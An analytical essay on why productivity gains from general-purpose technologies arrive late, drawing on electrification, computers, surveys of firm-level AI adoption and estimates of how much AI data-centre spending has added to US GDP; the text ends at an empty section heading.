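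Electric motors helped factories more by raising output than by saving energy. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but power made up at most about 3 percent of production costs, so the saving was worth less than 1 percent of the total. Unit drive let manufacturers place machines in the order of the work instead of in rows under a shaft, so materials travelled shorter distances and cranes could pass overhead. In 1901 an engineering professor who had collected manufacturers' reports said that output often rose by 20 to 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers, though satisfied manufacturers were probably the most likely to report.

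The table covers US manufacturing as a whole. It combines Devine's figures with the electric share for 1919 from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

| Decade | Electric share of factory power at the end | Change in output per hour | Change in output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | 25% | +14% | −15% |
| 1909–1919 | just over 50% | +12% | −18% |
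| 1919–1929 | about 78% | +72% | +52% |

Electricity supplied less than 5 percent of factory power in 1899 and half of it twenty years later, but output per hour did not grow any faster over that period. In the decade that followed, output per hour grew by 72 percent, and output per unit of capital rose after decades of decline.

David and Wright attribute the delay mainly to old factories, which still worked and so were not profitable to replace. Owners often added motors to the equipment they had. Electricity from utilities became much cheaper from about 1914 to 1917. In the 1920s, when investment conditions were good, companies built new single-storey plants designed around unit drive. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries, which suggests a common cause.

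Electricity was one of several common causes. The United States ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier, which gave employers a strong new reason to use less labour. British factories had electrified about as far as American ones by the late 1930s, but total factor productivity (TFP) in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9 percent a year from 1924 to 1937, compared with over 5 percent in the United States in the 1920s. David and Wright think American schools and management practices account for part of the difference.

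### Earlier gains near cheap power

Some factories gained from electricity much sooner. In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) compared productivity in industries that had needed a lot of power before electrification with productivity in those that had needed little. They checked whether the gap grew faster in US counties near hydroelectric plants, where electricity was cheap. By 1900, having a hydroelectric plant within 70 kilometres had raised labour productivity in the industries that needed more power by about 4 percent relative to the others. By 1920, the advantage was about 11 percent.

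When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared industries across the country, they found no clear gain until 1930. The long delay in national figures may therefore come from averaging a few places that had cheap power with many that did not. They conclude that the main obstacle was the price or absence of electricity. Factories near hydroelectric plants reorganised within about ten years.

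The evidence is indirect, because figures for electricity use by industry and county exist only for 1920. A 4 percent gain by 1900 also seems high given that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of factory power nationwide, although the share was presumably higher near the plants.

Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, used data on 714 individual cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Mills that electrified raised labour productivity by 10 percent and TFP by 9 percent relative to those that did not. Mills that relied entirely on electricity were more productive than mills that combined it with steam or water, which fits David's view that old equipment limited the gains. These estimates are averages over all the years after a mill electrified, so they do not show how quickly the gains came.

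A gain of 10 percent is also small beside the 72 percent rise in output per hour in the 1920s. Cotton mills may have had less to gain than other factories, and comparing a mill with its own past leaves out the benefits of building a new one. In other industries, electrified factories produced over 30 percent more per worker, but some of them may already have been better run. Damron cites estimates that electricity accounted for between a quarter and a half of TFP growth in US manufacturing in the 1920s.

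The surge was also much weaker outside manufacturing. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, find that manufacturing, about a quarter of the private economy, produced about three quarters of US TFP growth in the 1920s. In the private economy as a whole, TFP grew faster in 1929–1941 than in the 1920s. They also reject the idea that indirect benefits of inventions such as electricity drove growth across the economy.

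The newer studies explain the delay differently without changing its length much. National manufacturing productivity still took off only after 1919, but many factories were waiting for affordable power rather than struggling to learn how to use it.

Most of the wait for results from electricity came before factory owners bought motors, which makes it an adoption lag rather than a decades-long wait after the purchase. Applying the electric shares to Devine's totals gives about 15 million horsepower of electric drive in 1919 and 34 million in 1929, so factories added more than half of the 1929 capacity during the surge. The increase somewhat overstates the shift to electric drive, because unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive for the same machines.

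Power stations are a closer match for today's data centres than factory motors are. Utilities invested heavily in large central plants between 1910 and 1920, and factory productivity surged in the 1920s. On that comparison, output lagged infrastructure spending by about ten years, but this is a single case, and the First World War took place during the investment period.

### Computers and the productivity figures

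In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one "can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", as Brynjolfsson and colleagues recall. US productivity growth picked up about eight years later and slowed again after 2004.

One explanation for the lag is that businesses still had few computers. According to figures that David and Wright cite, computers provided 0.56 percent of the services that US businesses got from their equipment in 1979, 4.9 percent in 1985 and 18.4 percent in 1992. At the 1985 share, even very useful computers could not have raised national productivity much. This explains Solow's remark well, but not the slowdown after 2004, when computers were far more common.

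Another explanation is that much of the gain came from making computers rather than using them. Bakker and colleagues cite an estimate that industries producing information and communications technology contributed 0.43 of the 0.79 percentage points of annual US TFP growth between 1974 and 2012. Chip makers could produce far more computing power from the same inputs, which raised national productivity even if their customers gained nothing. The United States would benefit less from similar progress in AI chips, because Asian firms manufacture most of them.

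Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead emphasise reorganisation that official statistics don't record. But they estimate that true TFP growth in 1995–2004 was above the official rate, because firms were still building unrecorded capital faster than before. If they are right, the surge was not the second half of a productivity J-curve, when official growth is higher than true growth.

Basu, Fernald, Oulton and Srinivasan (2003) tested the reorganisation explanation in *The Case of the Missing Productivity Growth*. The United States and Britain invested heavily in computers and communications equipment in the 1990s, yet TFP growth rose in the United States and fell in Britain. If firms need years to reorganise, an industry should benefit from equipment it bought long ago but lose some output while it adapts to new purchases. US industries fitted this pattern in the late 1990s. TFP grew faster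 in industries that had invested heavily in the 1980s and, among industries with similar past investment, more slowly in those that were increasing their spending.

Most of the US acceleration in their data occurred in industries that used the equipment, not in those that made it. That does not contradict the estimate for 1974–2012, which covers a much longer period. On this view, Britain was still investing in changes that would raise output later. But almost any country with disappointing results could be at that stage. By the 2010s, British productivity growth had slowed along with that of other rich countries.

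David and Wright also attribute the lag to the design of computers. In the 1970s, companies bought machines built for a single task, such as word processing. The personal computer displaced many of these in the 1980s because it could do many tasks. Many personal computers served as terminals for older mainframes, much as early electric motors had turned factories' old drive shafts. Personal computers also created new tasks, such as making slides, and improved the look of documents more than they raised office output. A general chatbot could similarly improve the wording of employees' emails more than it raises their output.

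In 1999, David and Wright thought that specialised handheld devices and computer networks might lead to a broad surge in productivity, but warned that computing's resemblance to electricity could not show that one would come. Companies adopted both technologies, but productivity growth slowed after 2004.

### The productivity J-curve in five countries

If heavy spending on software hides productivity growth, the effect should also appear outside the United States. *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States between 2006 and 2020.

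Like Brynjolfsson and colleagues, they inferred unrecorded capital from the stock market and used it to correct each country's TFP growth. They estimated how the market value of listed companies varied with their buildings, machinery, research, software and organisational capital (investment in how a company is run).

Official figures understated US growth in almost every year, by as much as 1.6 percentage points in 2019. Software alone accounted for up to 1.4 points. In Germany and the United Kingdom, the error from software was below 0.4 points for most of the period, and Japan's combined error was close to zero. The clearest J-curve came from organisational capital in the United Kingdom, which led official figures to understate growth by up to 0.8 points and then overstate it after 2018.

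The US correction is very large. If official TFP growth in 2019 was near its 2005–2017 average of 0.4 percent, the corrected rate would be about 2 percent. That is close to the 1.98 percent a year that Bakker and colleagues give for 1948–1960, a period known for strong growth.

The software figures are weak evidence for such a claim. Bounfour and colleagues did not observe how much software each company owned, so they multiplied its total assets by the average share of software in its industry. For subscriptions, they applied the share of overheads that Japanese companies spent on information and communications to all five countries. Two companies of the same size in the same industry can therefore appear to own the same amount of software even if one has spent ten times as much on it. The method may also attribute to software whatever else makes software-heavy industries valuable, including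 the market power of American platform companies.

Some of the national estimates were also implausible. In France, for example, a dollar of software was associated with less than a dollar of market value, which would imply negative hidden investment. Bounfour and colleagues kept a national estimate only if it was positive, statistically significant and above the asset's price. Otherwise, they used the estimate for all five countries combined. Replacing low estimates while keeping high ones tends to increase estimated hidden capital. It also makes other countries look more like the United States, because the combined sample includes American companies.

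The contrast between countries probably holds despite this problem, because none of the US estimates needed replacing and the effects elsewhere stayed small even with the replacements. Bounfour and colleagues also reached the same conclusions when they assumed no hidden investment wherever an estimate was too low.

They did not find the later rise of the J-curve in the United States. The understatement was greatest in 2019, near the end of the data. They consider the faster US productivity growth since then consistent with their results, but their data end in 2020 and so cannot show that hidden capital caused it. They expect AI to produce a stronger J-curve in the United States than elsewhere because American companies invest more in AI.

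### Technologies that never paid off

Electricity and computers are well-known examples because they eventually transformed the economy. Economists rarely write about waiting for a transformation that never came. The label "general-purpose technology" adds to this selection bias, since people usually apply it after a technology has spread. David and Wright note that some lists of these technologies already include lasers and the factory system, and they doubt that history has been long enough for so many revolutions.

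Suppose that three in ten technologies that attract heavy investment eventually transform the economy. Suppose also that output disappoints for the first ten years in all the failures and in 80 percent of the successes. After ten disappointing years, the chance that a technology will succeed is

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 26 percent

The delay has slightly lowered the chance from 30 percent. Someone who had studied only the successes would see that most started slowly and might take a slow start as a good sign. The numbers are invented, but the error does not depend on them. A history of delayed success shows that a technology can be valuable even when output is weak, but evidence that AI is valuable has to come from elsewhere. That history is even less useful for judging whether investors will profit, since many of the companies that laid fibre-optic cable lost money even though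 the cable was useful.

The length of the delay also depends on when the count begins. Electricity took almost forty years from the first factory motor to the productivity surge of the 1920s, but only about twenty from the time it supplied 5 percent of factory power. For AI, the starting point could be the first research in the 1950s or the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and the choice can shift a forecast by decades.

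Several differences suggest that AI could raise output faster than electricity did. In North Carolina, a nearby hydroelectric plant made electrification more likely only within about 30 kilometres, whereas a firm can rent an AI model anywhere with an internet connection. Renting also avoids much of the initial cost. Damron found that corporations were more likely to electrify than partnerships and individual owners, mainly because corporations had more capital invested. An AI company can also improve its model for all customers at once, while a factory had to buy and install each new motor itself.

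Other differences could make AI slower to raise measured output. Manufacturers in the 1920s faced a sudden rise in wages just as cheap power became available, and firms may have no such pressure to reorganise around AI. The surge also came in factories, which make goods that statisticians can count fairly well. Much of the work AI can do is in services, where even large improvements may not show up in the statistics. David and Wright give the example of airlines that began taking telephone reservations around the clock, which benefited customers but did not raise the airlines' measured output.

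## What firms that adopt AI gain, and how soon

A firm can start using AI as soon as one employee opens a chatbot, so estimates of how many firms use it depend heavily on how researchers define use. Most executives say AI has not yet changed their firm's productivity, though many expect it to within three years. The clearest evidence that adopting AI can lower productivity at first comes from American factories that adopted older kinds of AI.

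### How many firms and workers use AI

The US Census Bureau sends a survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. The share of firms that said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent by late 2025, according to Tabarrok (2026) in *AI and Employment*. The Bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, and the new wording raised the share to about 18 percent. The share rose from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent around the end of September 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

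These figures count every firm equally, regardless of size. Larger firms use AI more. In Willison's latest averages, 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees use it, compared with 23.8 percent of those with 20 to 49. Around the turn of 2026, the 18 percent of firms that used AI employed 32 percent of workers, according to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*. Many of those workers may not have used it themselves.

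Other surveys give much higher numbers. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries and found that 69 percent of firms used AI, including 78 percent in the United States. Both this US figure and the Census figure of 32 percent give larger employers more weight, so weighting cannot explain why one is more than twice the other. But the executive survey set no two-week limit, and it counted robots and image processing as AI. Only 41 percent of firms across the four countries used language models to generate text.

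In a 2025 Gallup survey cited in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), 40 percent of US employees said they used AI at work, twice the share in 2023. Most use was light: Yotzov and colleagues found that US employees, including those who did not use AI, averaged 1.8 hours a week in December 2025, and that executives averaged about 1.5 hours.

Those hours limit how much AI could have added. In a 40-hour week, 1.8 hours is 4.5 percent, so even doubling what people did in those hours would have raised their total output by only 4.5 percent. The limit is looser for agents that work for hours without supervision, which have become much more capable since that survey.

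Appel and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, compare the spread of AI with that of earlier technologies. The first mass-market personal computer came out in 1981, and it took another 20 years for most US homes to have a computer. The internet took about five years to reach the level of use that AI reached in two. But AI could spread faster because people could use it on computers and internet connections they already had. Trying a chatbot was also a smaller commitment than buying a computer in 1985, so fast adoption of AI is weaker evidence that people rely on it.

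### Lower productivity in US factories

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for a dip followed by a gain in US manufacturing. They used a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants in 2021 and a second dataset that follows about 55,000 firms from 2012 to 2017. The data predate ChatGPT, so AI here means tools such as cameras that spot defects and software that predicts when a machine will fail. About 23 percent of plants used some form of AI in 2021.

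McElheran and colleagues scored each plant on how widely it used AI. Plants with higher scores produced more, but they were also larger. The advantage disappeared when they compared plants of similar size in the same industry. When they also accounted for management, equipment and other digital tools, a plant whose score was one standard deviation higher had 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity (TFP).

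That comparison could still be misleading if AI users differ in ways the survey does not cover. To separate cause from selection, the researchers needed something that affects AI use but has no other effect on productivity. They chose plant managers' answers about obstacles to using AI. About 12 percent said a lack of AI expertise had prevented or delayed their use of it. Plants without this problem scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on AI use, and their output per worker was about 6 percent lower. If AI use is the only reason for that difference, a full standard deviation of AI use would cut output per worker by more than half. The same method gives a 44 percent loss of TFP.

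Scaling up from 0.083 to 1 multiplies the difference, and any error in it, by twelve. A manager who has never thought about AI has no reason to complain about missing expertise, so the plants without this complaint may include some that are less ambitious. If lower ambition alone made the plants without the complaint 2 percent less productive, it would account for about a third of the estimated loss.

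McElheran and colleagues checked for this in workshops that make small custom batches and in single-plant firms, two groups where expertise made no difference to AI use. They found no significant productivity difference in either group, which supports their method, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference of 6 percent.

The 44 percent figure, even if correct, applies only to plants whose use of AI depended on having the expertise, about 3 percent of the sample. Many of these plants belonged to large firms but had digitised little of their own information. A third method compares each firm with itself in 2012, a year in which the researchers assume almost nobody used AI. By 2017, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2 percent lower productivity. A loss of 1 to 2 percent is a more sensible guide to the average firm than 44 percent.

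At least part of this was a real delay in output, not just missing entries in the accounts. Plants that used more AI accumulated half-finished goods while they bought more robots and cut staff.

Plants at least 25 years old had the largest loss, an estimated 68 percent of TFP by the expertise method, while younger plants had no clear loss. The older plants also dropped management routines that had worked well, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor staff. Dropping these routines would by itself cut productivity by 32 percent, which is roughly a third of the older plants' loss once compounding is taken into account. A plant that first loses 32 percent has to lose another 53 percent of what remains to end up 68 percent down. McElheran and colleagues use the same 32 percent figure but attribute about half of the loss to the missing routines.

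### A slow recovery

Firms that used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years. For each additional standard deviation of AI use, employment grew about 0.8 percent more, revenue 0.5 percent more and revenue per worker 0.3 percent more. Among very young firms, the gain in revenue per worker was about 2 percent.

This is a small recovery for the average firm. At 0.3 percent every four years, a firm that had lost 2 percent would need more than twenty years to recover it, unless growth sped up. The figures are also hard to reconcile, because revenue per worker should fall when employment grows faster than revenue. The researchers adjusted each estimate for a different starting level, which may explain the mismatch.

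The growth figures also cover only firms that survived until 2021. If other adopters failed because AI cost them too much, average growth across all adopters would be lower. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that the growth estimates are less reliable than those for the early losses and are probably too favourable. They could not observe when, or whether, the gains outweighed the losses.

The study is good evidence that AI can disrupt a production line. It is weaker evidence about an accounting firm that subscribes to a chatbot, because the firm has no machines to rearrange and can cancel the subscription the next month.

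### What executives report

Evidence on newer AI comes mostly from executives. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 of them, mostly chief financial officers at US firms, around the end of 2025. They asked how much AI had changed output per worker. They also asked how much it had changed revenue and employment, and worked out a second figure from the answers:

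implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

| Year | Executives' direct estimate | Implied by revenue and employment |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 2026 (expected) | 3.0% | 1.8% |

The gain executives perceived in 2025 was therefore three times the gain implied by their answers about revenue and staff. Both columns are survey answers that nobody checked against company accounts.

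Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects delayed revenue and better quality that sales do not yet show. They note that the direct estimate for 2025 equals the implied figure for 2026, as it would if revenue took a year to catch up. The two figures also roughly match within each sector. But the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives who may have been too optimistic about 2025. The gap is 1.2 points in both years, so they did not expect it to narrow.

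A firm's revenue can also rise without the economy becoming more productive. The gains were most closely linked to using AI to develop products or reach customers, rather than to cut costs. A better product is a real improvement, but if a firm uses AI to win customers from a competitor, its revenue per worker rises while the competitor's falls.

Yotzov and colleagues asked about longer periods and found smaller gains. Across the four countries, 89 percent of executives said AI had not affected sales per employee over the past three years. The average gain was 0.29 percent, or about 0.1 percent a year. Over the next three years, executives expected an average gain of 1.4 percent, and those in the United States expected 2.3 percent. The US executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues expected a gain almost that large in 2026 alone, which suggests that such forecasts depend a good deal on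 how researchers ask for them.

The averages also depend on a few firms. Executives chose from ranges, and Yotzov and colleagues counted any expected gain above 5 percent as 7.5 percent. The 12 percent of firms in that group account for more than half of the total expected gain. If their gains averaged 20 percent instead, the overall average would be about twice as high. The survey is therefore better evidence that most firms have gained nothing than of how much the most successful ones have gained.

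In earlier surveys, firms whose executives expected faster sales growth tended to grow faster, but each additional point of expected growth went with only about half a point of actual growth. The effect of AI is harder to predict than next year's sales because the technology changes every few months. US employees, whom the same researchers surveyed separately, expected AI to raise productivity by only 0.9 percent over three years.

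### Why saved time may not become output

Experiments on single tasks, many of which Imas reviews, often show much larger gains than these surveys. In the best-known early trials, from 2023, programmers with an AI assistant finished a set task 56 percent faster, and consultants with GPT-4 worked 25 percent faster on tasks that suited it. On a task that did not suit it, the consultants did worse than colleagues without AI. These results are dated because the models are several generations old.

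Results from later trials were more varied. In 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software they knew well. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards still believed it had made them 20 percent faster. METR's more recent estimates show a modest speedup, but the programmers' misjudgment matters for any survey that relies on people's own estimates. In another trial, programmers who used AI while learning a new tool finished only slightly faster and scored 50 percent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without it.

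AI helped much more in a Swedish breast-cancer screening trial with about 106,000 women, which reported its full results in 2026. Radiologists had 44 percent fewer scans to read, and screening found 29 percent more cancers. The effect on a hospital's recorded output depends on how radiologists use the time they save.

Suppose an employee at an insurance company spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week writing reports on claims. AI halves the writing time, which saves 5 hours, but checking the drafts for errors takes 2. The remaining 3 hours are 7.5 percent of the week. If the employee can spend them on more reports of the same value, output rises by about 8 percent.

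But the reports may need a manager's signature, and if the manager is already busy, drafts pile up and the company settles no more claims than before. This is Cowen's bottleneck argument applied to a single office. The company may also have no more claims to settle, in which case it would have to cut staff or find them other work to raise output per worker. In the Census survey from the winter of 2025–26, 95.7 percent of firms said AI had not affected their total employment, as Tabarrok reports.

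Competition can keep a gain in efficiency from raising revenue. If all insurers become 8 percent more efficient and cut their prices to match, customers benefit but revenue per worker stays about the same. Executives would then report no increase in revenue, even if they correctly say that their staff get more done. Statisticians adjust GDP for price changes, so they could still record the gain if they notice that customers are getting the same service for less.

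The time workers save with AI may have little effect on their pay or hours. Imas reports that, in a Danish study, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys on AI use to official records for 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI could affect. At firms that provided chatbots and training, 93 percent of workers had used AI at work and 19 percent saved more than an hour a day. Yet two years after ChatGPT's release, the researchers found no effect on earnings or working hours, and could rule out effects larger than 2 percent. Some workers had taken on new tasks, including checking AI output.

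However, earnings don't measure output, and employers or customers may have received the benefit of the time saved. The records also end before coding agents became widely useful. The study is strong evidence that saving time on tasks did not quickly change pay or hours, but weaker evidence about what firms gained.

### Investment, optimism or small gains

Supporters of the productivity J-curve can read these results as a temporary loss while firms prepare for later gains. The factory study fits this view, at least for the initial fall in productivity. The executive surveys fit it less well, because if many firms were in a dip, their executives should report lower revenue per worker. At least nine in ten of those Baslandze and colleagues surveyed reported no fall due to AI in 2025. This does not rule out a dip, since executives may not count the hours staff spend in training as an effect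 of AI.

Most firms also seem to be investing very little. The median firm in that survey had annual revenue of $46 million and expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026. The median expected gain in revenue per worker was zero. Staff time could add a lot to the cost, but a firm that spends so little probably has no large hidden investment that will pay off later. It is more likely waiting to adopt AI on a larger scale.

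Optimism could explain why executives perceive larger gains than they can find in their revenue. People can even mistake a slowdown for a speedup, as METR's programmers did. A third possibility is that the gains are real but too small to matter much, because people use AI for only a few hours a week, on work that wasn't limiting the firm's output.

The best test would follow firms for several years after they adopt AI, including those that close, and compare their inflation-adjusted output per hour with that of similar firms that adopted later. It would use tax or Census records instead of executives' estimates. If the early adopters first fall behind and then pull clearly ahead, their early losses were an investment. If executives keep reporting large gains while the records show none, the executives are too optimistic. If even the heaviest users end up only a percent or two ahead, the gains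 are small.

Firms will switch to better models along the way, so researchers should also check whether firms that reorganised early gain more from the same new model than firms that have only just started reorganising.

Repeated surveys will give a rougher answer sooner. If executives look back on 2026 and their answers imply a gain near 1.8 percent, that would support the idea that revenue is delayed. If their answers imply 0.6 percent again, and they again expect a large gain the following year, that would suggest they are too optimistic. British executives gave Yotzov and colleagues their first three-year forecast in early 2025, when they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.5 percent. By the following winter they expected 1.9 percent. The first forecast can be checked in early 2028.

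## What AI spending has added to measured US output so far

AI can add to measured output while companies build data centres, and again when firms use the finished systems. Estimates of how much building them has added range from a few percent of recent US growth to about two thirds of it. The effect of using AI is harder to find because it would show up as faster productivity growth, which has many other possible causes.

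### Furman's simulation of the buildout

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) estimates how much smaller the US economy would be without the data-centre boom. Companies now spend roughly $840 billion a year, about 2.5 percent of GDP, on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them. They would have spent some of this anyway, so Furman counts only the part above the 2015–2022 trend. The extra spending began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026.

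Most of it pays for foreign goods. Furman assumes that imports supply close to 90 percent of the computers, 80 percent of the communications equipment and 10 percent of the construction, or 75 percent overall. Subtracting the imports leaves

1.3 × (1 − 0.75) ≈ 0.3 percent of GDP

That is only the direct effect. Electricians who earn more on data-centre sites spend more elsewhere, which raises output further. But stronger demand also leads the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, which reduces spending on things such as housing. To include these reactions, Furman used FRB/US, a 284-equation model that the Federal Reserve's staff have used since 1996. As he explains in *What If?*, the model starts with adjustments that make it reproduce history exactly. He then changes one input, in this case data-centre investment, and solves the model again.

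The buildout alone raises GDP by about 0.3 percent and lowers the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points. The direct effect on GDP was also 0.3 percent, so the extra household spending and the drag from higher interest rates seem to roughly cancel out.

Rising share prices have added about as much to US GDP as construction has. Seven companies involved in the buildout account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of US listed companies since ChatGPT's release, and households whose shares gain value tend to spend more. Together, construction and AI stock-market gains have raised GDP by about 0.6 percent, lowered unemployment by 0.3 points and raised the Federal Reserve's interest rate by about 0.35 points. The 0.3 percent of GDP from share prices is less certain, because it depends on how much of the stock market's rise is due to AI and on investors staying optimistic.

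Furman warns that this is only one model. FRB/US tends to produce small effects, partly because it includes offsetting reactions that simpler calculations miss and partly because its equations rest on data from calmer times. It also handles supply chains and industry-specific shocks poorly, which is a weakness when the shock is a surge in demand for chips and electricians. But trade data suggest that the import share could be above 75 percent, which would make the effect on GDP even smaller.

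If spending levels off at 1.6 percent of GDP above trend, the rate Furman expects by the end of 2026, GDP would be about 0.45 percent higher by the end of 2028 than without the boom. If spending keeps growing by another 0.5 percent of GDP each year, the gain would be about 0.7 percent. These figures exclude any benefit from using AI.

### Why other estimates are higher or lower

In November 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, published a far larger estimate: AI investment had added about 1.3 percentage points to growth over the previous three quarters, when the economy grew by roughly 2 percent in total (Apollo, *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*). That month, Goldman Sachs forecast that AI investment would add only 0.2 points to growth in 2027, or 0.6 points including semiconductor investment, according to Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business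 investment in 2027* (2026).

Goldman's growth figure is low mainly because Goldman subtracts imported equipment. It still forecast that AI-related spending would rise from an annual rate of over $900 billion at the end of 2026 to $1.4 trillion a year later.

Slok's figure probably includes most of the imports. Furman finds that more than two years of extra spending have directly raised domestic production by only about 0.3 percent of GDP, so it seems unlikely that three quarters added 1.3 points after subtracting imports. A figure that includes imports shows how much of the growth in American companies' spending is due to AI, but much of that spending creates output in Taiwan or Mexico.

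The estimates also count different things as AI spending. Software and computers contribute the most to Slok's total, while Furman leaves software out. Americans write much of the software that US firms buy, so including it raises the estimate even after subtracting imports. But software also includes payroll systems and video games, and the national accounts have no separate line for AI. Soto and colleagues include software and power facilities in their approximation of AI spending. They find that AI-related categories contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 through early 2026, but that the net effect varied a lot from quarter to quarter because imports sometimes rose sharply.

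Another difference is between levels and growth rates. Furman's 0.3 percent is how much larger the economy is after more than two years of extra spending, or about 0.15 points of growth a year. Slok's 1.3 points in three quarters would be about 1.7 points over a full year. On this yearly basis, Slok's number is more than ten times Furman's, compared with about four times before the adjustment.

These estimates also need an assumption about what would have happened without AI. Companies bought more computers and software almost every year before ChatGPT, so Furman subtracts that earlier trend, while an ordinary growth contribution counts the whole increase in a category. He also lets interest rates respond, so other investment is somewhat higher in his scenario without AI. Using an ordinary growth contribution to estimate AI's effect implicitly assumes that the workers and money would otherwise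 have been idle.

Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* gives a middle estimate of AI investment's contribution to growth in 2025, at 0.4 percentage points as officially measured and 0.6 if the BEA counted the investment fully. Goldman economists had argued that imports cancelled out the entire contribution that year.

| Source | Period | Effect on US GDP |
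|---|---|---|
| Klein | Spring 2025, against the earlier trend | Level 0.2–0.3% higher |
| Morningstar | 2025 | 0.4 points of growth |
| Furman | Third quarter of 2026, against no boom | Level 0.3% higher, or 0.6% with share prices |
| Apollo | Three quarters before November 2026 | 1.3 points of growth |
| Goldman, in Reuters | 2027 (forecast) | 0.2 points of growth, or 0.6 with semiconductors |

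Statisticians may also miss some of the investment. Klein estimated in 2025 that GDP would have been about 0.4 percent higher if official figures had fully captured the five largest companies' spending. Goldman likewise says business investment statistics undercount semiconductors. If statisticians count a $30,000 chip as an import but not as investment, they subtract $30,000 that they never added, and measured GDP is $30,000 too low.

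Shares of GDP growth are easy to misuse because imports are subtracted from the total. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser until March, wrote in May that AI was "already 75% of GDP growth" in the first quarter, according to Fortune (2026). If, for example, consumption adds 1.5 points to growth, AI investment adds 1.5 and higher imports subtract 1, the economy grows by 2 percent. Consumption and AI investment then each equal 75 percent of growth. If the imports are mostly AI equipment, AI's net contribution is about half a point, or a quarter of growth.

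Furman's approach is the best of these for estimating how much AI investment has raised US output, because it subtracts both imports and what companies would have bought anyway. His exact figure is less certain, especially if official statistics miss some of the investment. But the effect on GDP could not be several times larger unless most of the equipment were made in the US, and most of it is imported.

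### Whether AI is crowding out other investment

Business investment as a share of GDP is at its highest since 1982, but according to Furman, private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, spending on nonresidential construction other than data centres and power facilities fell 13 percent after adjustment for building costs. Factory construction fell 22 percent, and office and warehouse construction each fell 13 percent.

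Baker (2026) argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that AI investment is crowding out other investment, meaning that it reduces other investment by competing for money, workers or materials. Businesses in several parts of the country report that they cannot find construction workers, and prices of computers and related equipment, which had been falling, rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter. The interest rate on ten-year US government debt has risen by about a percentage point in a year. Many observers blame AI borrowing for most of that rise, but Baker is not sure they are right.

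AI spending could delay output in the rest of the economy for years by crowding out other investment. If a food company plans to open a factory in 2027 but can't hire electricians until 2028, building the factory still adds to GDP, but the company loses a year of production. If AI caused the entire drop in other investment, equal to 0.7 percent of GDP, and each dollar of that investment would have produced 15 cents of output a year, then each year of reduced investment would lower later annual output by about 0.1 percent. The loss would grow if the shortage lasted, because the economy would add fewer factories and machines each year.

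Crowding out could also cancel some of the current gain in GDP. Other investment, especially in buildings, probably relies less on imports than AI hardware does. If American firms would have produced half of the missing 0.7 percent, the loss would be 0.35 percent, slightly more than the 0.3 percent Furman credits to the buildout. His simulation includes crowding out through interest rates but not through shortages of particular workers, so it could miss part of the loss.

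But AI may not have caused the drop from 16.8 to 16.1 percent. A category's share of GDP can fall while spending on it rises, if GDP grows faster. If GDP in dollars had grown by 10 percent over the period, other investment would still have risen by about 5 percent before adjusting for inflation. The construction figures are better evidence of a real decline because they are adjusted for costs.

Each kind of construction has reasons to decline besides AI spending. Government subsidies led to a boom in factory building that has since faded. Warehouse construction surged with online shopping during the pandemic, and Klein says it returned to normal before most of the AI boom. Remote work has reduced demand for offices. Baker notes that deportations have contributed to the shortage of construction workers, and that long-term interest rates may have risen because investors expect tighter monetary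 policy in general.

In August, Goldman economists found only limited signs nationally that AI spending was crowding out other activity, according to the Chinese news site iFeng. Data centres had grown to 9 percent of private nonresidential construction, but a decline in building subsidised factories had freed up workers and materials. The large technology companies paid for much of their AI investment by buying back fewer shares. Firms that use AI services still spent little on them, but about two thirds of that money came from cuts to other spending, so some displacement may be occurring there too.

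Wages and prices would help to distinguish the explanations. If data-centre builders are outbidding other firms, construction wages should rise fastest near new data centres, and other projects there should decline more than elsewhere. If firms want fewer offices and warehouses, wages for the workers who build them should be weak. Computer prices have risen, which fits the first explanation, since weak demand from other buyers would not have pushed them up. The evidence for crowding out is therefore stronger for computers than for buildings.

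### Whether the productivity harvest has begun

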